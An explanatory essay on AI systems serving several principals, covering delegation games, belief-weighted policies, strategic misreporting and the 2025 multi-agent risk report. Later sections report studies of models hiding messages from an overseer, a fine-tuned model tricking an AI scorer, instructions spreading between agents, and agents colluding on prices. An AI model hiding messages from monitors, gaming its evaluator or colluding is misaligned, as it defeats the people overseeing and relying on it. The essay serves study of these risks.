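The multi-principal problem reappears in the remainder R. Suppose the two pumping agents learn to cooperate and always choose the outcome with the highest combined score. Ana's agent happens to record 10 points for each unit of water, while Ben's records 1. Both agents rank the outcomes exactly as their owners do, so both are aligned. If both hold back, their combined score is 30 + 3 = 33. If only Ana's agent pumps, it is 50. The agents therefore cooperate fully, and Ana gets 5 units while Ben gets none.

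This outcome is Pareto-efficient. Sourbut and colleagues prove that agents that are aligned, capable and fully cooperative always reach a Pareto-efficient outcome for their principals. To guarantee the highest total, the agents' scales must also be in the same proportion as the principals'. Sourbut and colleagues describe these relative scales as one way to capture fairness. They leave open where the scales come from, but suggest that the scales might reflect the principals' instructions or the rate at which one good exchanges for another, whether or not these are fair.

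The two problems can be separated within a delegation game, though not completely. As with the two cars, cooperation can make the outcome efficient, but the choice among efficient outcomes depends on weights that somebody has to set. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that control and cooperation are together enough for good outcomes, which seems right only if "good" means efficient.

Ana and Ben would each most like 5 units, for an ideal total of 10, but the most they can have together is 6. This gap of 4 measures how much their preferences conflict. Greater skill cannot close it, because they want incompatible things. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this kind of gap disappears when the players have identical preferences.

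The experiments used randomly generated games. One set fixed three of the four measures at 0.9 and varied the other, using 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The principals did better on average as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in small games. The general pattern also held in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, although the theoretical limits were looser.

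In another set of experiments, the researchers tried to estimate the measures from samples of play. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, partly because someone who only sees agents acting together can't tell how well each would do alone. Neither set involved people or working AI assistants, so the experiments test the mathematics but don't show how often real agents fail in each way.

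### When principals disagree about the facts

If somebody has to set weights, a natural approach is to set them once and keep them. The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument that when principals agree about how likely each outcome is, a Pareto-efficient policy maximises a sum of their utilities (numbers for how much they value each outcome) with fixed weights.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this stops working when the principals have different beliefs. In its example, a robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

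Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 each would get from sharing. No fixed pair of weights produces a policy this attractive to both. If Alice's weight is below one-third, Bob always gets the cake. If her weight is between one-third and two-thirds, they always share the cake, and if it is above two-thirds, Alice always gets the cake.

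Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy has to shift weight towards whichever principal better predicted what the system observes. The policy multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and Ana gives a wet spring a probability of 0.9 while Ben gives it 0.3. If the spring is wet, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. If it is dry, they become 0.05 and 0.35, which rescale to 0.125 and 0.875.

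The proof uses an imaginary weighted coin, flipped before anything else happens. If it lands on Ana's side, her beliefs are correct and only her utility counts, and likewise for Ben. A policy is efficient for the two of them exactly when it is the best policy for this imaginary problem, for some weighting of the coin. An agent facing that problem would treat each observation as evidence about how the coin had landed. A wet spring is three times as likely if the coin landed on Ana's side, so an agent that observes one gives more weight to her utility.

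With the payoffs in the cake example, anyone whose weight exceeds two-thirds gets the whole cake, so a weight of 0.75 doesn't mean getting three-quarters of the water.

It may seem odd that Ben should get less because he was wrong about the weather, particularly if Ana could afford a better forecaster. The policy is efficient only according to the forecasts the principals made beforehand, which can't both be right. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from their bet, but only one of them will get the cake, which is worth 30 to that person. If their utilities can be added together, the bet always gives them a total of 30, while sharing would have given them 40.

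Critch and Russell's case for such policies is largely practical. Two countries that disagree about the future might each prefer a shared system of this kind to one with fixed weights. Critch's main motivation was to prevent races to build powerful AI, a goal that later became one of the objectives in ARCHES.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the rule and moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal believes the ice is firm, so every move succeeds. The other believes it is slippery, so each move fails with probability 0.2. They want the agent to reach different goals.

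When the ice was firm, the agent initially headed for the goal of the principal who believed it was slippery. After eight successful moves in a row, it turned towards the other goal. Eight successes have a probability of about 0.17 on slippery ice, so the weight of the principal who believed in slippery ice had fallen about sixfold relative to the other's. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. The principal who believed in firm ice had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero.

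Desai and colleagues also simulated what each losing principal would expect as the run went on. On firm ice, the loser stayed hopeful until the agent turned, when their expectations fell sharply. Desai and colleagues note that people in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

### When people have a reason to mislead the system

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what everyone wants. If it has to find out, people may have a reason to mislead it. Under the Nash bargaining solution, Ana's share of the 10 units is (10 + a − b)/2, where a is her fallback and b is Ben's. If she claims that her well yields 6 units when it yields 4, and the agent believes her, she gets 8 units rather than 7.

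An assistance game is a common model of how one AI system can learn one person's wishes. In it, a robot tries to help a human but is initially unsure what she wants. They share a goal, so she has every reason to teach it honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the model to a robot that serves several people with different goals. The robot tries to maximise the total of their payoffs, while each person tries to maximise their own, so honest teaching may no longer be the best strategy.

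The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about voting, implies that this problem is hard to avoid. It applies to rules that pick one option without using chance, when at least three options could win and people may have any preferences. Under any such rule, either one person always determines the outcome, or somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting what they want.

For example, Ana, Ben and their neighbour Cleo vote on whether to use the reservoir for irrigation, fishing or swimming. Ana values these at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. She knows that Ben will vote for fishing and Cleo for swimming. If she votes honestly for irrigation, there is a three-way tie, and a random draw gives her a third of 1 on average, or about 0.33. If she votes for fishing instead, it wins and she gets 0.4. (Because the draw involves chance, this case falls under a later theorem that Allan Gibbard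 proved in 1978, which leaves little more room for honesty. One rule that passes is to draw lots for who decides, but this gives up on compromise.)

There are two exceptions. If everyone has a single favourite water level and likes other levels less the further they are from it, a group of three can choose the middle of the three reported levels, and nobody gains by lying. A system can also charge people for the harm their lies do to others. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues set both aside in a follow-up paper later in 2020, because they expect people's preferences about real tasks to be too varied to meet the first condition and do not want a system that charges its users.

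They focus instead on robots that learn by watching people, and show that a common method is easy to manipulate. Roughly speaking, the robot aims for the average of what it has seen. If Ana demonstrates a water level of 8 metres and Ben demonstrates his true preference of 4, the robot aims for 6. If Ben demonstrates 0 instead, the robot aims for 4, which is what he wants. With more people, the best lie is your own target multiplied by the number of people, minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrations, or as close to that as you can get. A computer can calculate this quickly, so we can't rely on lying being too difficult.

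Whether a person gains by lying depends on what the other people want. In Fickinger and colleagues' experiment on a small grid, a simulated person did best by being honest when the other person had similar aims, but did better by exaggerating when the other person wanted something quite different.

### Making lies costly

As a remedy, Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from behaviour that matters to people in its own right, an arrangement they call "collegial". Suppose that, instead of filling in a ballot, Ana votes by spending a season using the reservoir in the way she chooses, and that this season matters to her as much as the final decision. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to her, while pretending to prefer fishing is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she no longer gains by lying. For votes among three people with three options, this change reduces the share of possible preferences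 that could make someone vote dishonestly from one-third to one-ninth.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments would have had consequences for their writers. This is a plausible conjecture, but they did not test it.

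I'm less optimistic about powerful systems. In one of their simulations, a strategic person became honest only when her demonstration mattered more than 100 times as much to her as what the robot did afterwards. When people train a system briefly and then use it for years, its later behaviour would usually matter more to them than the training, so the remedy looks weakest where people have the most to gain from lying.

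Honest demonstrations can also fail to reveal the option with the highest total value. Suppose that one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each demonstrates their favourite, which is worth 0.6 in total. Nobody demonstrates the middle option, which is worth 0.8 in total. Fickinger and colleagues describe a robot that rewards people only for actions they have not already shown it, so that they gradually reveal their whole ranking. This limits how badly the robot can do, but with M options the best choice may still be better than the robot's average result by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of M log M.

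### What the models leave out

All of these models begin with a list of principals, and none contains a rule for deciding who belongs on it. If Cleo lives downstream and is not on the list, a division of the water can be efficient for Ana and Ben while her fields dry out. If she is added with a fallback of zero and there are 10 units to divide, the Nash bargaining solution gives Ana 6 units and Ben and Cleo 2 each. Ana and Ben both get less than they would without her, so both have a reason to keep her off the list.

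They also barely address people changing their minds. In Critch and Russell's work, the weights change but each principal's utility function stays the same. Ben can lose influence because of a wet spring, but he can't decide after a dry summer that he cares more about the fish than about his crops. The principals must also know one another's beliefs when they create the system, and must already have learned what they can from their disagreement. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical, and suggest that future systems might help people share information before they settle on a policy.

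It is also unclear who may stop the system. The principals in a delegation game cannot act once they have delegated, and Sourbut and colleagues list changing this as future work. In the design that gets people to reveal their rankings, the robot decides when to stop learning and start acting. Critch and Russell also leave the question of how principals could keep control to future research.

This last omission matters a lot for the theorem. Ana accepts a small weight after a dry spring because she expects a large one after a wet spring. If Ben can switch the system off whenever his own weight becomes small, she has no reason to accept the bet, and the policy loses much of its appeal. If he can't switch it off, he may be stuck for years with a powerful system that gives his interests almost no weight.

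## What do the 2025 multi-agent risk reports say about AI systems interacting?

Research on how advanced AI systems might fail when they interact grew out of two agendas from 2020, the same year as ARCHES. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, January 2020) proposed ways to avoid conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change the course of civilisation. It draws on international relations, game theory and machine learning. In a discussion of the version published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton explained that wars can start because a state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to honour a peace settlement later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. This can happen even if both sides know all the relevant facts and could divide what they are fighting over.

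*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* followed in December and has a broader subject. It defines a cooperation problem as one in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so, with examples ranging from driving on a motorway to preparing for pandemics. It contrasts "vertical" problems between an agent and its principal with "horizontal" problems among several principals. The paper also inspired the Cooperative AI Foundation.

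These researchers knew of Critch's work on delegation, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists him in its acknowledgements among those who gave input. Clifton later helped organise the foundation's February 2025 report, in which Hammond and colleagues moved from listing research problems to asking how specific harms might arise.

### Two questions, three failures

That report distinguishes three failure modes by whether the agents have the same goals and whether we want them to cooperate.

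| | We want the agents to cooperate | We do not want them to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Same goal** | Miscoordination, if they fail to | Collusion, if they do |
| **Different but overlapping goals** | Conflict, if they fail to | Collusion, if they do |

If the agents' goals are completely opposed, one can gain only what another loses. Cooperating could not make them all better off, so Hammond and colleagues do not count these cases as failures to cooperate.

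Here, two agents have the same goal only if they want exactly the same outcome. Two sprinters who both want the gold medal have different goals, because each wants a different person to win. Relay teammates come closer, although each may also want to run the final leg. People rarely share a goal exactly, but a developer can easily give two AI agents the same one.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They think conflict and collusion may get worse, because these arise from the agents' goals, which more capable agents are better at achieving.

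### Cars that follow different rules

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when an ambulance approaches two cars from behind. They fine-tuned (trained further on specialised examples) one copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 on American rules, which require drivers to move right, and another on Indian rules, which in their version require drivers to move left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described simulated road scenes in words. Each driving model then chose a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or keeping its speed, without coordinating beforehand. A run failed if the two choices together blocked the ambulance.

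Ordinary copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40 runs, while the American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40. Two drivers who each picked a side at random would clash about half the time, so the American and Indian models did worse than chance.

The researchers had taught the models incompatible habits, so the clash is not very surprising. Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that the test leaves out the complex sensors and continuous control of real driving, so it is weak evidence of how often real cars would fail in this way. But it shows why testing systems one at a time is not enough, since each model was following its own rules correctly.

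Some of the report's experiments came from a 2023 hackathon, which probably explains why the models were already old when the report appeared. Newer models could presumably settle the question with a short message, except when agents must decide in a split second or communication is impractical.

### Sharing a lake

The report's main example of conflict is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents, all running on the same language model, fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently.

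The agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tons are left, which grow back to 80. After the second month, 20 tons are left, which grow to 40. In the third month, the agents ask for 60 tons and empty the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and on two mathematically equivalent scenarios, about sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a shared river. They ran each scenario five times. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). Of the 13 models in the main results, eight never did. Most of these eight usually exhausted the resource in the first month, so each agent got about 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have had over the year.

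Next, the researchers gave groups of four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a sustainable pattern, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others. Only a third of these groups lasted the year, although in some cases the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Hammond and colleagues describe the typical collapse of a shared resource as a cascade, in which one agent takes too much and the others respond by taking more. That may be true of some resources, but for most of the models they tested, Piatti and colleagues attribute collapse to the agents' failure to work out how their catches would affect the group in the long run.

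One remedy was to prompt each agent to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, a moral principle known as universalisation. This significantly improved the agents' results, but the added sentence also gave them the threshold above which the stock would shrink, which they would otherwise have had to calculate.

If many of the early failures were failures of arithmetic, better models should have fewer of them. The follow-up work mostly supports this. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setting. Large models could sustain the fishery without the extra sentence, but smaller ones could not. The study also found that DeepSeek-V3 could lead the weaker GPT-4o-mini to behave more sustainably when the two were in the same group.

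Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, later tested eight newer models, several of them small, in a harsher version of the fishery in which each agent had to obtain seven units of fish a round. An agent that fell short had to use its savings, and dropped out permanently if it had none. At least one agent was still fishing after 12 rounds in 72.5% of the 40 runs, and the group finished without any agent starving in 52.5%.

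The 72.5% is the closer match to GovSim's survival rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because Rehm used only the fishery, the easiest of the three original scenarios, and added the threat of starvation. Still, cooperation in this game no longer seems to require the largest models, though it also seems fragile. When Rehm let the lake's capacity decline until it could sustainably provide 28 units a round for agents that needed 35, no group finished without starvation.

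Nearly all of these experiments used copies of one model, which may make cooperation easier. An agent that expects the others to reason exactly as it does can choose a fair share and assume they will do the same. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example in which five agents each catch 10 tons in the first month without any of them proposing it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses the same model for every agent in a team, so that differences in ability don't affect its results. This is sensible in an experiment, but competing companies will often deploy different models.

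Agents can also keep the lake's fish from running out and still use the lake poorly. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) restates an older result in economics, that people who each choose for themselves can do worse than they could by acting together, even if they don't exhaust the resource. *Kant-Q* (2026) gives an example using simple learning programs instead of language models. With one training method, the fish lasted all year and the agents caught an average of 113 tons each, but some caught much more than others. With another, which learned a single action for all five agents, each caught 120 tons. This is an excellent result for a developer who controls every agent, but it is less helpful to rival fishing companies, because the second method in effect has only one decision-maker.

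### Petrol prices and hidden messages

The best-known evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began in 2017 to use software that sets prices based on past prices, competitors' behaviour and the weather. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that adoption raised margins over regional wholesale prices by 9% in markets with more than one station and by 28% in markets with exactly two.

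Margins rose much more at stations with only one rival, where it is also easiest to avoid a price war. Software that predicted demand better might also have raised margins, but it would not readily explain that difference. Hammond and colleagues think the results strongly suggest collusion.

The stations' owners need not have planned this. Suppose a program learns that its rival quickly matches any price cut, so that a cut wins few customers and reduces the profit on each sale. Both programs may then learn to keep their prices high without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is awkward for the law because it is hard to say that such a program intended to collude.

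This case involves real companies and customers, unlike the fishery. But the software was much simpler than today's language-model agents, so the study is better evidence that learning algorithms can collude than that advanced agents will do so.

There is some evidence that language models could collude in less visible ways. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues summarise, one model tried to hide a message in ordinary-looking text so that another model could read it but an overseer could not. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability, which fits the prediction that more capable systems will be better at colluding. The researchers had told the models to hide messages, so the experiment tested whether they could do it, not whether they were inclined to.

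Secret messages would undermine the many AI safety proposals that rely on one system to check another.

Remedies are still underdeveloped. One idea is to change a market's tick size, the smallest amount by which a price can move. Hammond and colleagues cite the same study in two places, once to say that a larger tick size can obstruct collusion and once to say that a smaller one may reduce the incentive for it.

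### Private information

The three failure modes describe what goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that explain how agents get into these situations. Several can apply at once, as when private information starts a dispute, rapid reactions escalate it, and a lack of trust keeps the agents from ending it.

Private information can prevent a deal that would benefit everyone. Suppose an agent is selling a van whose owner would accept anything above £4,000. The most the buyer would pay is either £5,000 or £9,000, and the agent considers these equally likely. If it asks for £5,000, it is sure to sell and gains £1,000. If it asks for £9,000, it sells only half the time but gains £2,500 on average.

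The seller's agent therefore asks for £9,000. If the buyer's limit is £5,000, there is no sale, although both people would have been happy with a price of £4,500. The buyer's agent cannot solve this by saying that its limit is £5,000, because it would have a reason to say so even if the limit were higher.

This is conflict as defined above, and neither agent has made a mistake. More intelligence would not necessarily help, because the problem comes from the agents' incentives. Greater skill could sometimes make things worse. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent, trained only to maximise profit, that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled other traders about the state of the market.

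AI agents may also have ways to solve this problem that people lack. Because an agent is a computer program, it might be able to prove what its code will do. It could also withhold a secret unless the other agent's code rules out using that secret to get a better deal. Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni showed in 2023 that this kind of conditional disclosure can make new, efficient agreements possible. Hammond and colleagues list putting such ideas into practice as future work.

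### What competition rewards

Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. After training, developers and customers select further by keeping some agents and replacing others. Hammond and colleagues worry that these pressures could produce aggressive or deceptive agents even if nobody wants them.

The danger is clearest when agents are rewarded for beating each other. Suppose an action lowers an agent's score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. An agent trained to maximize its own score will learn to avoid this action, but one trained to maximize its lead over the rival will learn to take this spiteful action because it increases that lead by 2 points.

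Competition affects different models differently. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, agents played a repeated game in which each could give something up to help others, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents based on Anthropic's model Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time across generations. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, while those based on Google's Gemini often fell below 60%. Hammond and colleagues note that the models had similar capabilities at the start, and suggest that their dispositions explain the difference.

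If that is right, developers have some influence over how their agents respond to competition, though they may still have commercial reasons to choose agents that win. Models can also pick up bad habits from human writing, such as wrongly treating negotiations as zero-sum.

### Promises and threats

Ana's and Ben's pumps drained the reservoir because the agents running them had no way to make a deal and keep it. Economists call a promise a credible commitment when others believe the person making it will keep it, perhaps because breaking it would be impossible or would leave that person much worse off. Software could make such promises easier to keep. For example, an AI system could commit to erasing a secret after using it, which a person cannot do.

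The same ability makes threats more effective. A criminal who encrypts a hospital's files can more easily collect a ransom if software guarantees that payment will restore them. An agent that has irrevocably committed to a demand also pressures everyone else to give in, but if two agents commit to incompatible demands, neither can back down.

Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. The system could deter an attack only if it was hard to override, but this also made a false alarm more dangerous. Governments and others may be similarly tempted to remove people from other decisions, because a threat is less convincing if a person can still call it off.

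In some runs of Rehm's fishery simulation, agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the simulation enforced any law that a majority approved. When the lake could feed everyone, groups that could pass laws finished without starvation in 75.0% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that could not. This is encouraging, although the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

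When the lake could not feed everyone, the power to make laws barely helped. Only 2.5% of groups finished without starvation. The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member and leave enough fish for the rest, but they almost never passed them (3.4% under majority vote).

In a separate test, Rehm gave models the same law in different forms. The law passed 8% of the time when a preview of its effects named the agent to be removed, and 55% when the removal would happen in a later crisis. A difference remained even when models saw the law's full code, and most voters described the removal in their own words, so not knowing about the removal does not seem to fully explain the difference.

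These results suggest that commitment helps most when there is an agreement that benefits everyone. If someone has to lose, the agents still need to decide who. They may also accept a harsh rule more readily when its harm is still in the future, which is a reason to be careful about letting them make commitments that nobody can undo. A reserve of 100 units, which the agents could distribute by law, raised the share of groups that avoided starvation to 27.5%. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.

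### Groups with abilities or goals of their own

Hammond and colleagues use the term "emergent agency" for cases in which a group of AI systems has abilities or goals that none of its members has individually. Similarly, a termite colony can build a mound that no termite could build alone.

AI systems that each look fairly harmless in a safety test might have dangerous abilities when combined. For example, one system might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules, and a third work out how to synthesise them. Together they could form an automated laboratory capable of designing dangerous chemicals.

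It is less obvious what it means for a group to have a goal. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a group when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Their example is a set of moderation programs on a social network. Each program is meant only to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together they might steer users' political opinions so consistently that it becomes useful to describe this as the group's goal.

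This is the most speculative of the seven factors. It is the only one whose chapter has no case study, and Hammond and colleagues know of no clear example of dangerous collective agency among advanced AI systems. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Jones and colleagues, described in the chapter on security. They combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that did not. The two models together produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone.

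Together, the models could do something they couldn't do separately, but this depended on an adversary who divided the task between them. The experiment therefore doesn't show a group of agents developing a goal of its own.

### Networks, feedback and attacks

The other three factors concern how problems spread. Network effects occur when the connections between agents turn a small fault into a large one. In one of the report's experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. Using the text, it could at first correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. Faults can also appear in many places at once if most agents run on a few similar models.

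Destabilising dynamics arise when agents react to each other's reactions. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other until both were asking about $24 million for a biology textbook. In the more serious flash crash of 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Critch and Krueger blamed trading algorithms for the crash, but Hammond and colleagues point to later studies, which found that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to it without causing it.

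The last factor is security. A group of agents can divide an attack into steps that each look innocent, and an attacker who takes over one agent may be able to reach others. In a study by Gu and colleagues, a single malicious image could spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. Agents can also attack the systems that supervise them. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on documents that mentioned a way to trick language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get a high score. It tried the trick in about 4% of cases when told that another model would score the reviews, and in no cases when told that a person would score them.

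### Are these ordinary risks under a new name?

A sceptic might say that much of this is familiar. If an agent empties a lake because it can't do the arithmetic, its developer should build a better agent. Malicious instructions that spread through a network are a job for computer security, which has dealt with worms and coordinated attacks for decades.

Hammond and colleagues reply that fixing each system separately would leave important problems unsolved. Agents perfectly aligned with different people can still conflict when those people's interests diverge. Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across many, and systems that pass their safety tests individually can be dangerous in combination. They accept that teams of hackers and networks of infected computers already pose multi-agent security risks. But human teams are limited by how fast people can coordinate, and existing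 automated attacks mostly follow fixed strategies. Advanced agents could divide up tasks and change their plans as defenders respond.

The theoretical part of this reply is convincing because both agents in the reservoir example are aligned and capable, so neither has a fault for a developer to fix. The experimental evidence is more mixed, even by the report's own standard, which excludes risks that could arise in essentially the same way with one system. The driving failures and the petrol prices clearly meet that standard, because both depend on how one system responds to another.

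Other cases are less clear. A single model in charge of the whole lake might also have emptied it in 2024 if it could not predict how the fish would recover. One model rewriting its own article eight times would presumably lose facts too. Researchers already study the tricking of scorers in single systems as "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

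## How do the 2025 reports treat the people the agents act for?

Hammond and colleagues often mention the people behind AI agents, mostly to explain where an agent's goals come from. For example, rival petrol stations use pricing software because their owners compete, and a faithful agent takes its user's side in a dispute. Hammond and colleagues say much less about what these people owe one another or which of them may give an agent orders. Much of this follows from two short passages near the start of their report, one on the risks in scope and one on who counts as a principal.

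### The scope rule

Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise "in essentially the same way" with a single AI system, though they add that this does not make such risks less important. They apply the rule to alignment itself in a footnote, so they do not study how to make one agent do what its principal wants, which is probably the best-known problem in AI safety.

Multi/single delegation involves only one AI system by definition, so the rule excludes most of it. ARCHES describes problems that can arise with a single system, such as a committee member fearing that the system will learn of her plan to shut it down, or two founders disagreeing about how to use it.

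The rule also places only part of multi/multi delegation in scope. When two self-driving cars crowd onto the same motorway, the congestion is in scope because it comes from how the cars respond to each other. The surgeon's claim to a clear road every morning is out of scope because she would have the same claim if a single traffic computer steered both cars.

Some disputes between people are still in scope, because Hammond and colleagues include risks that become much harder, or change in kind, when several agents interact. In an example from their discussion of fairness, one system divides three irrigation permits between Ana and Ben, and another divides three days' use of a tractor. Neither system can divide its items evenly. If both give the extra item to Ana, she gets four items and Ben gets two. If the systems decide together, each person can have three. Small amounts of unfairness can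 therefore add up across systems, even when each divides its own items as fairly as it can.

Without some boundary of this kind, a report on multi-agent risk would have to cover all of AI safety. But the rule is based on the number of AI systems, not the number of people. It therefore includes a clash between two agents that serve one person, but excludes a disagreement among a million people if it would be much the same with one system.

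### A principal can be a group

In another footnote, Hammond and colleagues allow a principal to be a person, a group or anything else that an agent might serve. Unlike Critch and Krueger, they do not require a group to be united to count as a principal, so a coalition government divided over its budget can be one.

This makes it harder to say when an agent is aligned with its principal. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo jointly own an agent that manages the reservoir, and they rank its possible uses as follows.

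| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | irrigation | fishing | swimming |
| **Ben** | fishing | swimming | irrigation |
| **Cleo** | swimming | irrigation | fishing |

Two of the three owners prefer irrigation to fishing, two prefer fishing to swimming, and two prefer swimming to irrigation. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. Each owner has clear preferences, but majority voting does not give the group a consistent ranking. Until the owners choose some other rule, it is unclear what the agent should be aligned with.

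Hammond and colleagues also judge outcomes by how well the agents do. Their definition of conflict compares outcomes for agents, not for the people behind them. When they discuss shared resources, they say that "welfare" means how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, not anyone's wellbeing. This makes little difference if everyone has a faithful agent of their own, but it matters more for people who share an agent or have none. For example, if assistants reserve every restaurant table in town, a family without an assistant can't get one, but a measure based on agents' outcomes doesn't count that loss.

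### Several principals with separate agents

Hammond and colleagues distinguish single-principal from multi-principal settings most explicitly when they discuss miscoordination. They point out that agents with different principals can have nearly the same goal. For two self-driving cars on the same road, for example, avoiding a collision matters far more than getting slightly ahead.

In these cases the number of principals matters because agents that serve different people may not have trained together, and so may have to work with unfamiliar partners. This is a problem even though the principals don't disagree, since both passengers want to arrive safely.

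People's differing interests matter more in the discussion of conflict. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that serve their users well to show the same mixture of cooperation and competition as human society. When several agreements would be better than none, agents may make incompatible demands and reach no deal. One remedy is a principle that selects a single agreement, such as the Nash bargaining solution.

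In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues mention social choice and fair division but set them apart, because the best-known approaches in those fields assume a central decision-maker who wants to combine everyone's preferences. The distinction is reasonable for independent agents, which have nobody in that role. But an assistant that serves a committee is a central decision-maker, so they set aside the research that best fits multi/single delegation, where several people delegate to one AI system. They return to this research in their chapter on ethics.

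Two negotiating agents can use Nash's rule to reach a settlement, and a single agent can use the same rule to divide water between Ana and Ben. Negotiating agents mainly need a rule that they will both follow, but when a single agent gives Ana 7 units and Ben 3, Ben also needs a reason to accept his share. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of a "right" outcome is contentious, but they do not pursue what would make an outcome acceptable to the people who get less.

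### When alignment is not enough

Under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", Hammond and colleagues conclude from results like those on delegation games that researchers should put more effort into agents that can cooperate for their principals' joint benefit.

They then consider principals who are "egregiously misaligned with one another". They concede aligned agents can do less to help such people, and suggest that not deploying agents at all may still avoid making matters worse. They also think real zero-sum situations are fairly rare, whereas well-meaning people often get drawn into conflicts.

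Disputes between principals can still be common even if this is right about zero-sum situations. When Ana and Ben divided 10 units of water, both gained from a deal, so the situation was not zero-sum, but they still disagreed about whether Ana should get 5 units or 7. Once they had agreed not to waste any water, every extra unit for one meant one less for the other. Better cooperation between agents could help them reach that agreement, but it would not settle how to divide the water.

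### One agent for everyone

Hammond and colleagues come closest to the multi/single chapter of ARCHES when they discuss pluralistic alignment. As a partial solution, they suggest that people whose agents might clash could sometimes share one agent instead. The agents then no longer have to cooperate with each other, but the shared agent has to respect the preferences and values of all its principals. The report cites work on such agents by Fickinger, Desai and their colleagues.

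When Ana and Ben share one agent, they move from what ARCHES calls multi/multi delegation to multi/single delegation. Hammond and colleagues write that this "transforms" the problem, which seems slightly overstated. Ana and Ben already had different interests in the water when each had a pump. Sharing an agent ends the race to drain the reservoir, but they still have to agree on how to divide the water.

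Hammond and colleagues recognise that this is difficult and think research on social choice could help. One of their examples concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the usual way of pooling people's comparisons corresponds to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

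Suppose five people rank three answers, and an answer gets two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third. Three people rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins, although three of the five people like A best.

B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But a developer who pools everyone's comparisons has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it, and the people who made the comparisons did not agree to that rule.

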